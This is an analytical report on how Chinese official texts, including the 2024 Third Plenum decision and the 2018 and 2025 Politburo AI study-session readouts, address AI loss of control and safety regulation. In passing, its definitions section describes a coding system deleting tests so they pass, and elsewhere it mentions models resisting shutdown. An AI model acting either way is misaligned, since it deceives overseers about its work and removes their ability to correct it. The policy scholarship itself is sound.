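# Loss of control and misalignment in Chinese official AI safety documents

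## How Chinese official documents rank and what "loss of control" means in them

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that a system acts in ways people cannot direct, correct or stop. Since 2024, Chinese Communist Party and state texts have begun to name it among the risks of AI. The bodies that issue these texts differ greatly in standing, and the Chinese words for "safety" and "control" have several uses in them. The importance of a sentence about AI escaping control therefore depends on where it appears and what it refers to.

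The Party and the state each issue documents. Party documents carry political authority, which works on officials. State documents can carry legal force, which reaches companies and citizens. The main kinds, in rough order of standing on each side, are these:

| Text | Who issues it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The Party's Central Committee, at a plenary session | Directs Party bodies and officials; puts no direct duty on companies |
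| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary | Sets a direction for officials |
| Study-session readout | Xinhua, the state news agency, after a Politburo meeting | Signals what the leaders care about |
| Article in the Party's theory journal | *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal | Explains or develops the Party's line |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone |
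| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binds everyone, within the law |
| State Council plan | The State Council | Gives ministries and local governments tasks and dates |
| Ministry rule | One ministry, or several jointly | Binds companies, within the law and State Council acts |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The Standardization Administration of China | Keeps products that fail it off the market |
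| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The Standardization Administration of China | Nothing by itself |
| Guidance framework | A technical committee | Nothing by itself |

### Party texts

The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, is "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Decisions of the Central Committee, which acts for the Party between congresses, rank just below it. By convention, a text that a Party body has collectively approved outranks the words of any one leader, though Xi's concentration of power has probably narrowed that gap.

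On AI, Xi seems to have used that power sparingly, at least in the early years of regulation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2023) found no sign that Xi was managing the details of the rules. State media had not described him as directing them, and many provisions originated with academics and think tanks. Xi's phrases set goals, and others work out the details. Sheehan's example is a 2018 speech in which Xi called for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable". Policymakers then had to work towards those three goals, and nobody could openly adopt a policy against them.

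A Politburo study session is a meeting of the Party's top leaders at which an academic or government expert leads a discussion of one subject. CSIS treats the choice of subject as an important signal in itself. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the April 2025 session on AI, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society said the sessions let experts inform the leaders and let Xi tell industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers. The public sees only the readout, the news report that Xinhua issues afterwards. Analysts therefore rely on a close reading of a short, carefully edited summary, and a detail missing from it may have been discussed in the session but cut.

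Articles in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, are harder to rank. Sheehan counts the Party's ideological journals among the places where it formally sets out its doctrine, so publication there gives an article some standing, but the author matters more. A speech by Xi keeps its authority when *Qiushi* prints it, while an essay by a scholar or a mid-ranking official shows what the editors found acceptable and perhaps useful.

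### Laws, rules and standards

The Legislation Law sets the ranking of state documents. In China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the constitution comes first, followed by laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and then rules. The ranking does not include Party documents. Article 91, the most important article for AI, bars a ministry from adding to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. So a Central Committee decision or a speech alone would not allow a ministry to require developers to test whether their models resist shutdown. Rules from different ministries have equal authority, and the State Council decides which applies when two conflict.

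State Council plans work more like Party texts. The New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 mainly promoted the industry, as Sheehan notes, but it also set a timetable for AI regulation up to 2030. Ministries and other agencies also issue opinions and notices, which are not enforceable under Chinese law.

Standards supply details that rules leave open. Under the Standardization Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017), organisations must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. Technical documents from standards committees rank below both kinds of standard. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls them interim "quasi-standards" that guide industry until a national standard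 exists (*What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024).

A document can still matter more than its formal status suggests. The binding interim measures on generative AI of July 2023 require certain providers to pass a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, a technical document of March 2024 set the standard for that assessment. The document was nominally voluntary, but a provider that ignored it would have had trouble showing that it complied with the measures.

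The AI Safety Governance Framework, which has appeared in three versions since 2024, belongs at this lowest level. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as "not a binding regulatory document". The official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document. Companies can depart from the framework without breaking the law, but it matters because standards and rules may follow from it.

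### The CAC and TC260

Two bodies are responsible for most of these lower-ranking texts. The first, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council set up inside the propaganda system in May 2011 to manage online content. Since 2018 the CAC has been directly under the Central Committee. It uses a state name when it regulates companies and a Party name when it acts as the office of the cyberspace commission that Xi chairs. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) points out that this gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

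The CAC can impose heavy penalties on companies. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars for breaches of data and cybersecurity law, and it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Its legal status is less clear. The laws that give the CAC its powers distinguish it from "State Council departments", and DigiChina asks whether its provisions count as ministry rules at all. The CAC usually has ministries co-sign its AI regulations, which according to Sheehan wins their support and strengthens enforcement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the CAC and three other bodies jointly issued the measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025.

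TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes the Framework. The committee dates from April 2002 and formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database*, but in practice the CAC guides it. The agenda in SESEC (2026) lists an address by a CAC deputy director at the committee's plenary session on 31 March 2026. The official notice of the third Framework, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the CAC as guide and lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, alongside research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs sees this as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy without issuing new binding law. The mix of drafters also makes the Framework a fair record of what Chinese specialists close to the regulator agree on, rather than of what the Politburo has decided.

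### How a phrase becomes a rule

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, by Sheehan, rejects the idea that China's AI rules came from edicts at the top. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: an event, such as the release of ChatGPT; the ideology of Xi and the Party, which defines what sort of problem the event poses; debate among scholars, companies and journalists; and the ministries, which draft the text. Ideas move back and forth between the layers. This model is looser than the simplest account, in which a Party text names a problem, the responsible ministry writes a rule, and a standards committee supplies the technical detail. The CAC itself often brings an issue to the Central Committee, then drafts the rule once the Committee approves.

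The time between a Party text and the rules that follow it varies a great deal. On 7 December 2020 the Central Committee issued an outline on the rule of law that called for measures on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see. The CAC published a draft rule in August 2021 and the final rule on 31 December, less than thirteen months after the outline. Ethics review took longer. The Ministry of Science and Technology circulated a draft on the ethics of science in July 2021, and the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council turned it into a Party-state opinion in March 2022. The ministry issued measures for science as a whole in September 2023, according to Geopolitechs. Measures specific to AI came out only on 2 April 2026, the date on the notice reproduced in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (b2fxxx, 2026). The algorithm rule dealt with the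 spread of information, which was already the CAC's core business, and that probably explains much of the difference. No agency has a similarly established responsibility for loss of control.

### *Anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposes separating the two and distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that outside threats do to the system. For example, a car's perception software may endanger people by performing poorly even if it has no fault, and an attacker may take it over; both are *anquan* risks.

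Zhao thinks using *anquan* for both safety and security causes practical problems. For example, a developer may argue that a self-driving car is safe in every identified hazard, but an attacker could still install a false software update. A reviewer who sees only an "*anquan* problem" may check the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the update system. Zhao would use *anbao* (安保) for security but leave the titles of laws and standards as they are.

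In official usage, *anquan* is broader than either "safety" or "security". TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the technical document of early 2024, includes guidance on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues from such material that the Party's political goals remain central to the official idea of AI safety. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* goes further, saying that the official definition puts regime security first. Both have good evidence about the category as a whole, but the category can include a serious concern about runaway systems as well as censorship, so the heading "AI *anquan*" is weak evidence for or against that concern.

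### Four meanings of "control"

The regulator's oldest concern is controlling information content. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required output to "embody Core Socialist Values". In this sense, control fails when a chatbot produces a forbidden sentence, even if it does exactly what its user asked.

"Loss of control" can mean losing control over dangerous knowledge, which is the meaning most likely to mislead a reader who searches for the phrase. The second Framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The fear is that terrorists could learn from an AI system how to build such weapons, which could happen even if the system were perfectly obedient.

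In English-language AI safety, "loss of control" means the loss of human control over a system's actions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) in the heading of one of its principles and asks for arrangements under which "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

The clearest example of "control" meaning control by the Party-state is "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which the April 2025 readout uses about chips and software. DigiChina's editor explains the phrase as freedom from troublesome foreign dependence. Party-state control overlaps with human control, since the Party could not control an AI system that no person could stop, and Sheehan and Singer count that among the Party's fears. But if people whom the Party does not trust have firm control of a system, it is under human control without being under the Party's.

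The word "controllable" (可控) on its own, as in Xi's 2018 phrase, could have several of these meanings. It is evidence of concern about loss of control only where the surrounding text refers to what the system itself might do.

### Misalignment

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. For example, a coding system told to make all tests pass might delete the tests. People can often notice and correct such a gap, so a misaligned system may still be under control. Control can also fail without misalignment, for instance when an automated process runs too fast for anyone to interrupt.

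Chinese researchers use the technical term *duiqi* (对齐), literally "lining up", for alignment. Official texts more often describe loss of control than the misalignment that leads to it. In Geopolitechs' summary, the first Framework's extreme case is an AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. Official texts also use value terms such as "people-centred" (以人为本), which describe whom AI should serve but not whether a particular system has learned the goal its developers intended. Wording about deception, hidden goals or resistance to shutdown is therefore more informative about misalignment than wording about values.

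### Five tests of priority

Language is declaratory when it states a concern without imposing a duty, a cost or a penalty on anyone. Five questions help to tell declaratory language from a working priority:

1. Is the language specific about what might go wrong?
2. Does it bind anyone?
3. Does the state fund or staff the work?
4. Does anyone enforce it?
5. Does it hold when it conflicts with growth?

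Content control is an example of a high-scoring area. The 2021 algorithm rule is binding, and it specifically requires platforms to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. The CAC also built a registry where developers must file information about their algorithms, which needs staff to run it. Spending is harder to trace because the CAC does not publish its budget. Enforcement can be equally hard to interpret from outside. For example, the DiDi fine was made public without the reasoning behind it.

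Rules on loss of control will be hardest to maintain when they conflict with economic growth, for which regulators have relaxed even content rules. The April 2023 draft measures required generated content to be "true and accurate", which language models cannot guarantee. Scholars and companies argued over the draft, and the final measures were, in Sheehan's words, "significantly less restrictive". TC260 later dropped a requirement that services use only foundation models registered with the authorities. It would therefore be unfair to expect rules on loss of control to prevail in every conflict with industry. The official principles also leave the order of priority unclear. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and then, in the next phrase, for priority to innovation. The clearest evidence that regulators put control ahead of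 growth would be a case in which one delayed or refused a valuable product because its developer could not show that people would stay in control of it.

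## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

On 18 July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a programme of reforms to be completed by 2029, including a promise to set up a system for regulating AI safety. The programme's official English title is "Resolution", though the Chinese word (决定) means "decision". The Committee holds several full meetings, or plenums, in each five-year term, and has traditionally used the third to announce economic reforms, as in 1978, when it began the policy of "reform and opening up". According to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, a client briefing by the consultancy Hutong Research, Xi chaired the drafting group for the 2024 text, and three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, were vice-chairs.

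### The clause on AI safety

According to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the decision mentions AI four times. Two mentions promote AI, as a strategic industry and as a field for international cooperation. The other two, which are in different chapters, concern its regulation.

In the official English text of the decision, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the CPC Central Committee undertakes to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in chapter XIII, on national security, under item 51, on public security governance. Item 51 covers, in order, major public emergencies and disaster relief; workplace accidents, including investigations to establish who was liable; food and drug safety; and monitoring and early warning for biological risks. The AI clause comes last, in the same sentence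 as a promise to strengthen the cybersecurity system.

The Chinese clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it more directly than the official English does, as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official version translates *jianguan* (监管), the usual word for what a regulator does to an industry, as "oversight", which is weaker because it could mean only watching. It also adds "to ensure", which has no counterpart in the Chinese, where the commitment is to establish a system and not to achieve a result.

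"Safety" was also a choice. The CPC Central Committee's Institute of Party History and Literature made the translation, and within item 51 alone it rendered *anquan* in several ways, as a comparison with the Chinese text shows:

| Chinese phrase in item 51 | Official English |
|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public security |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety |
| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity |
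| 网络安全 | cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence |

Translations of some earlier documents had referred to AI "security", according to *2024 in Review*, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The new wording suggests that the translators had accidents and harm to the public in mind. It is only modest evidence of what the drafters meant, and Chinese officials work from the Chinese text.

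### The clause on generative AI

The other regulatory clause is in chapter X, on culture, under item 40, on cyberspace governance. The Committee undertakes to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). The sentence before it calls for officials to manage news and online public opinion together, and the sentence after it deals with the online environment and the protection of minors. The main concern is therefore almost certainly what chatbots and image generators show the public, although the clause also covers developing the technology.

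The two clauses also use different verbs. The Committee would "improve" (完善) the mechanisms for generative AI, which already existed under the interim measures of 2023, and "establish" (建立) the AI safety system. The leadership evidently regarded AI safety regulation as something China did not yet have, which is hard to explain if the phrase was only another name for content control.

### What a plenum decision sets in motion

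The decision has 15 parts, 60 items and more than 300 reform measures, according to a Science and Technology Daily report on the Party's 19 July press conference. Tang Fangyu, a deputy director of the Central Policy Research Office, said there that all the measures concern institutions and mechanisms, and that some refine earlier reforms while others are new. Item 3 sets the same deadline for all of them, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2029. Because the decision contains so many measures, a measure's inclusion is a weaker sign of priority than the document's rank suggests.

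Under Item 57, the Central Committee leads the overall design of the reforms, and Party committees at every level plan and carry them out in their own regions and departments. These include the Party groups that run ministries, so in practice much of the work falls to ministries. The published text does not match individual measures to ministries, however, so it does not show who was assigned the AI clause.

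The leadership promised a regulatory system for AI while its ministries were arguing over how much regulation to have. A plenum decision does not bind companies, and this one asks for major reforms to have a solid legal basis. The most obvious basis for AI was a national AI law planned for 2024, but The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that it had dropped off the government's work agenda because officials disagreed. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. Most security officials, according to The Economist, saw falling behind America as the bigger risk.

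On 12 August, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen gave Xinhua an interview about the decision and cyberspace governance. According to AI Safety in China's summary, his plans for AI began with developing China's own large models and computing power, followed by guiding applications in various sectors, and then keeping to safety or security "bottom lines", partly through new standards. TC260 published the first Framework a month later.

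### The official study guides

The Party publishes study material after a plenum to tell officials what it expects of them. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) reports that five books, some of them study guides, came out on 24 July. One official guide to the decision, which CSIS has partly translated as the *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee*, consists of essays by State Councilors and ministers. Another, Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, covers the AI clause in question 97, which asks why China needs the new system. The answer gives three reasons.

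The first is the speed of AI development. The guide describes AI as a disruptive technology that could change employment, strain law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It calls for forward-looking regulation to prevent harm.

The second reason is economic growth, and here the guide does warn against putting growth ahead of safety. It tells officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety". "Extensive growth" (粗放增长) is an old term in Chinese economic policy for wasteful expansion that relies on adding more inputs, but the surrounding passage is specifically about AI. It mentions safety risks that are hard to foresee, and asks officials to assess each "disruptive innovation" for loopholes or blind spots and to deal with them promptly.

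The third reason is China's role in global governance. The guide mentions American standards, European legislation and the British safety summit of 2023, and says China should help lead. It also objects to "small yard, high fence" policies (小院高墙), the usual Chinese label for American technology controls.

Some of The Economist's claims about this guide go further than the text. It reported that the guide says AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and therefore requires AI to be controllable at all times. The Chinese verb is the weaker "bears on" (攸关), and the phrase opens the passage on global governance. "Controllable" appears in earlier passages, as part of Xi's 2018 formula "safe, reliable, and controllable". The guide does not link the two ideas as The Economist did. CSIS's translation is also inconsistent on *anquan*, rendering the same Chinese words as "AI safety" in the heading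 of question 97 and "AI security" in the answer.

It is also unclear how much the guide reflects Xi's own thinking. The Economist wrote that Xi "is said to have personally edited" it, but gave no source. CSIS attributes the compilation to teams at Study Press, a publisher under the Party's Propaganda Department, and the Party Building Books Publishing House, which CSIS describes as affiliated with the Organization Department. Xi did chair the drafting of the decision itself, which may be how the rumour started. The guide is good evidence of what the Party wanted officials to learn about the clause, but weak evidence of Xi's personal views.

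A commentary in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for advanced techniques to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. He contrasts it with an official explainer that mentions employment, privacy and international norms but does not explicitly mention frontier risks. That description fits question 97. Officials could learn from the two texts that the Party wanted AI regulated in advance, but not which dangers it considered most pressing.

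### Two readings from 2024

Many foreign analysts concluded that AI safety had moved up the Party's agenda. In a first reaction quoted in Bit Wise, Sheehan called the wording "the clearest indication we've seen" that such concerns had reached the top leaders and that they intended to act. The Economist thought Xi had signaled that he took the "doomers" seriously, meaning people who believe AI could threaten human existence. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI more cautiously called the clause one of the strongest public signals of concern and left open how it would be implemented.

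Sheehan's later article bases this view mainly on the clause's position. Because the clause appears alongside disasters, unsafe drugs and biological hazards, Sheehan infers that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, and is confident that the clause does not refer to AI-generated content, which the document covers elsewhere. The difference in verbs supports that inference. But the clause's position is better evidence of the scale of the harm than of its cause. Item 51 could cover a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, a failure in an AI system that controls a power grid, or a hacker taking over that system. The closest topic to the clause is cybersecurity, which appears in the same sentence, so the clause could also be read as a demand to protect AI systems from attack. Loss of control would fit too, but nothing in item 51 singles it out. The Economist therefore claimed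 too much when it linked the clause to the doomers' fears.

Hutong Research argued the opposite the day after the full text appeared, saying that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens". It cited the decision's clause on generative AI, which appears among measures on propaganda and public opinion. It also pointed to three years of Chinese rules that had dealt mostly with online content, and expected regulators to keep using familiar methods.

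This is a convincing reading of item 40, but it fails as an account of the whole decision because the briefing's section on AI governance does not discuss item 51. China Media Project found that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", but mistakenly presented the safety system as a means of carrying out the clause on generative AI, although the two are three chapters apart. Hutong's point about habits has held up better than its reading of the text. The CAC, which began as an internet regulator, set out plans for AI under the decision in August and guided the Framework in September.

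### What the clause leaves out

Neither the clause nor the rest of item 51 mentions loss of control. The clause does not refer to frontier models or any other particular kind of AI system, and it sets no budget, penalty or deadline apart from the general one of 2029. It also does not name a responsible agency, which may be because of rivalry within the government. Sheehan noted in August 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance.

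Earlier and lower-ranking Chinese texts had been more specific. Sheehan recounts that in September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the idea. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks that November, though it placed no new requirements on signatories and, as Sheehan points out, China had diplomatic reasons to sign. The plenum gave AI safety a much higher rank than any of these texts had and attached a domestic task to it, but its decision did not include the earlier explicit language about human control.

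### Whether the system exists

By late 2026 China had built only parts of the promised system. In January 2025, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) was still discussing why the country needed such a system and how to build it. Zhang and Li, two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed that government should lead, with help from markets and professional communities. A year later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote that defences for AI safety were still at an exploratory stage and that traditional management methods fitted AI poorly.

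In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was still calling for progress on AI legislation and for "accelerating the construction" of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The newsletter found this slightly more specific than the brief reference in the previous year's report.

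So far, China has the Framework, which is guidance, and a number of separate laws, rules and standards, most of which deal with other AI risks. No single law or regulator combines them into an AI safety system. The Central Committee set itself a deadline of 2029.

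## The Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025

The Politburo, the 24 leaders at the top of the Party, held study sessions on AI on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. The second took place nine months after the Third Plenum promised a regulatory system for AI safety. At that session, Xi warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Neither session's official summary describes an AI system escaping human control.

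### How a study session works

A study session lasts about two hours and covers a subject the general secretary considers a priority, according to an anonymous analyst writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions after taking over the Party in 2002. Party officials choose the lecturer and help prepare the lecture. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 took more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three rehearsals. The leaders are therefore unlikely to hear anything Xi's staff did not expect.

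The sessions usually take place in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET adds that the Politburo always invites an outside expert, but People's Daily Online lists Politburo members themselves as the speakers in January 2023 and January 2024.

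Each readout gives the subject and the lecturer's name, reports that the members listened carefully and held a discussion, and then summarises Xi's speech. In 2025 that summary took up six of the eight paragraphs. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, "put forward work recommendations", but the readout omits them, along with the members' questions and any disagreement. The full text of Xi's speech sometimes appears in *Qiushi* months later.

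A session is a strong sign of attention, but not a policy decision. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks sessions mostly settle and broadcast the leader's existing views. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the first AI readout, listed other uses, including building consensus among the leaders and improving their public image. Policy can follow, though sometimes slowly. In 2021, the industry ministry issued opinions on blockchain that quoted a 2019 session.

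By April 2025, AI was the only science and technology subject on which the Politburo had held two study sessions, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). This is good evidence that the leaders cared about AI, but much weaker evidence that they cared about its dangers, since they could have held both sessions to promote chips and economic growth.

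### The 2018 readout

The first session came a little over a year after the State Council's AI development plan. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University who sat on a committee advising on that plan. Most of Xi's speech concerned research, industry and competition with other countries. He said AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI pulls other fields along.

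Risk comes up near the end of the last paragraph, after passages on health care, smart cities and the use of AI in public security. Xi asked officials to strengthen "the analysis and prevention of potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then called for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to keep AI development healthy.

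The readout mentions autonomy once, listing "autonomous operation" among the new characteristics of AI, along with deep learning and human-machine cooperation. In context, this is a sign of technical progress, and nothing in the passage suggests that an autonomous system might be hard to stop.

### General AI and risk in 2023

Between the two sessions, the Politburo discussed AI at one of its regular meetings on the economy in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The published readout called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), an innovation ecosystem around it, and attention to risk prevention. According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first Politburo readout to promote general AI.

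The Chinese term can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, or general-purpose systems such as the model behind ChatGPT. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, used "AGI" and wrote that the leaders had publicly raised concerns about its risks. The statement only partly supports this, because the leaders wanted officials to "take risk prevention into account" while developing the technology but did not explain what the risks were.

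A month later Xi chaired a meeting on national security that also dealt with AI. Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) quotes the meeting's call for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security", which in Party usage means above all the security of the Party's own rule. A senior official who read in 2023 that AI was risky therefore had at least as much reason to think of political risks as of losing control of AI.

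### The 2025 readout compared with 2018

The table lists what each readout includes about risk. The 2018 wording is from DigiChina's translation, and the 2025 wording is from CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and English side by side.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | "Current status and trends of AI development" | "Strengthening the development and supervision" of AI |
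| Description of the risks | "Potential risks in the development of AI" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What needs protection | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
| Response to the risks | "Analysis and prevention" | "Technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" |
| Rules | Research the issues; establish and improve laws and ethics | "Hasten to formulate and improve" laws, policies, norms and ethical standards |
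| Goal | Secure, reliable and controllable AI | The same three Chinese words |
| Place in the text | Near the end of a paragraph on public services | A paragraph of its own |
| AI escaping human control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most important change may be the session's official topic, which was the development of AI in 2018 and both its development and regulation in 2025. The word used for regulation, *jianguan* (监管), had also appeared in the Central Committee's clause on AI safety. Regulation still received far less than half of the text.

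CSIS and CSET translate both the opportunities and the risks in that sentence as "unprecedented", which is slightly loose. In the Chinese text, the opportunities are 前所未有, "never existed before", and the risks are 前所未遇, "never encountered before". Xi's word for the risks emphasises that China has no experience of them, and does not imply that they are greater than any other risk China has faced.

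Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are more specific than "analysis and prevention", because somebody would have to build them. But the readout does not explain what the monitors would look for, who would receive a warning or what would count as an emergency. An official could satisfy it with a system that detects deepfake fraud or one that detects models that resist shutdown.

The word "controllable" was already in the 2018 readout, so its return in 2025 does not show any new worry about control.

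### Counting the sentences

Counting gives a rough measure of how the 2025 readout divides its space. The Chinese text that CSIS prints has eight paragraphs and 24 sentences, which can be sorted as follows:

| Matter | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Procedure, such as who lectured | 4 |
| Development: the importance of AI, research, chips, industry, data, funding and talent | 13 |
| Development and safety or regulation in the same sentence | 2 |
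| Risk and how to manage it | 2 |
| International cooperation | 3 |

One paragraph in eight concerns risk. Excluding procedural sentences, two of the 20 sentences are about risk, and more than six times as many are about development. Even the first risk sentence begins with the "unprecedented development opportunities" that AI brings.

The result depends on how the sentences are sorted. The share that touches on risk or regulation rises from a tenth to a quarter if it includes the two mixed sentences and the one calling for global governance rules and standards. The result also depends slightly on which text is used. CSET's translation lacks a sentence acknowledging China's weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, so a count based on it would include one fewer sentence on development.

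DigiChina's English version of the 2018 text has 32 sentences, two of them about risk and the rules to deal with it. Sentence breaks can shift in translation, but the amount of text on risk seems hardly to have grown in seven years. It did move within the document, and the text around it became shorter.

A count like this shows which topics the editors wanted officials to read about most. The readout is not a transcript, so the count does not show how long the Politburo discussed risk. It is also a poor guide to what the government will do, since one sentence ordering a licensing system would matter more than ten praising innovation. Neither year's readout has a sentence about loss of control, but that is weak evidence of how seriously the leaders take it.

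### What specialists found new and old

In DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that the Chinese leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They also thought it unusual for such a high-level document to give safety a whole paragraph, since most have only a sentence or two on it. That paragraph is only two sentences long, so the fact that it stands alone is better evidence of greater prominence than its length. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi had amplified China's existing position on safety without changing its direction.

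Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment went further, calling the speech Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expecting regulation to follow soon. Wagner and Zhou were less sure about the timing, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Their caution looks justified about legislation, because eleven months later the state's economic planners were still calling for progress on an AI law.

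Helen Toner of CSET was struck instead by how little had changed. The readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction), AGI or superintelligence. The usual arguments for taking loss of control seriously are about these systems. Toner also saw the choice of Zheng, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest developments.

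The choice of lecturers led ChinaTalk's analyst to nearly the opposite conclusion. Gao Wen, the 2018 speaker, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology had sometimes caused "disasters for humanity". The analyst therefore compared Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI who warn about its dangers.

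The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Gao's paper appeared three years after his lecture, and Zheng's remarks were general. Zheng had also described giving machines "self-awareness" as one of the three great challenges for AI researchers to solve, while the first AI Safety Governance Framework treats self-aware AI as an extreme danger. It is not publicly known whether either lecturer discussed loss of control with the Politburo.

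Analysts also disagreed about the absence of AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it fitted a strategy of competing with the United States through wide adoption of AI rather than a race to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute rejected the assumption that the Party would avoid AGI for fear of being unable to control it, and argued that policymakers would accept AGI if it were economically useful and had "basic safety mechanisms". Xi's emphasis on applications supports Loke's reading of current priorities, but it does not show what the leaders would do if a Chinese company came close to building AGI.

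### The resemblance to the Paris papers

ChinaTalk's analyst thought Chinese AI safety researchers had influenced the readout's wording. The analyst compared its call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response with papers from the China AI Safety and Development Association that were circulated at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and one of its more ambitious aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The analyst thought the ideas of safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan were "finding resonance at the very top".

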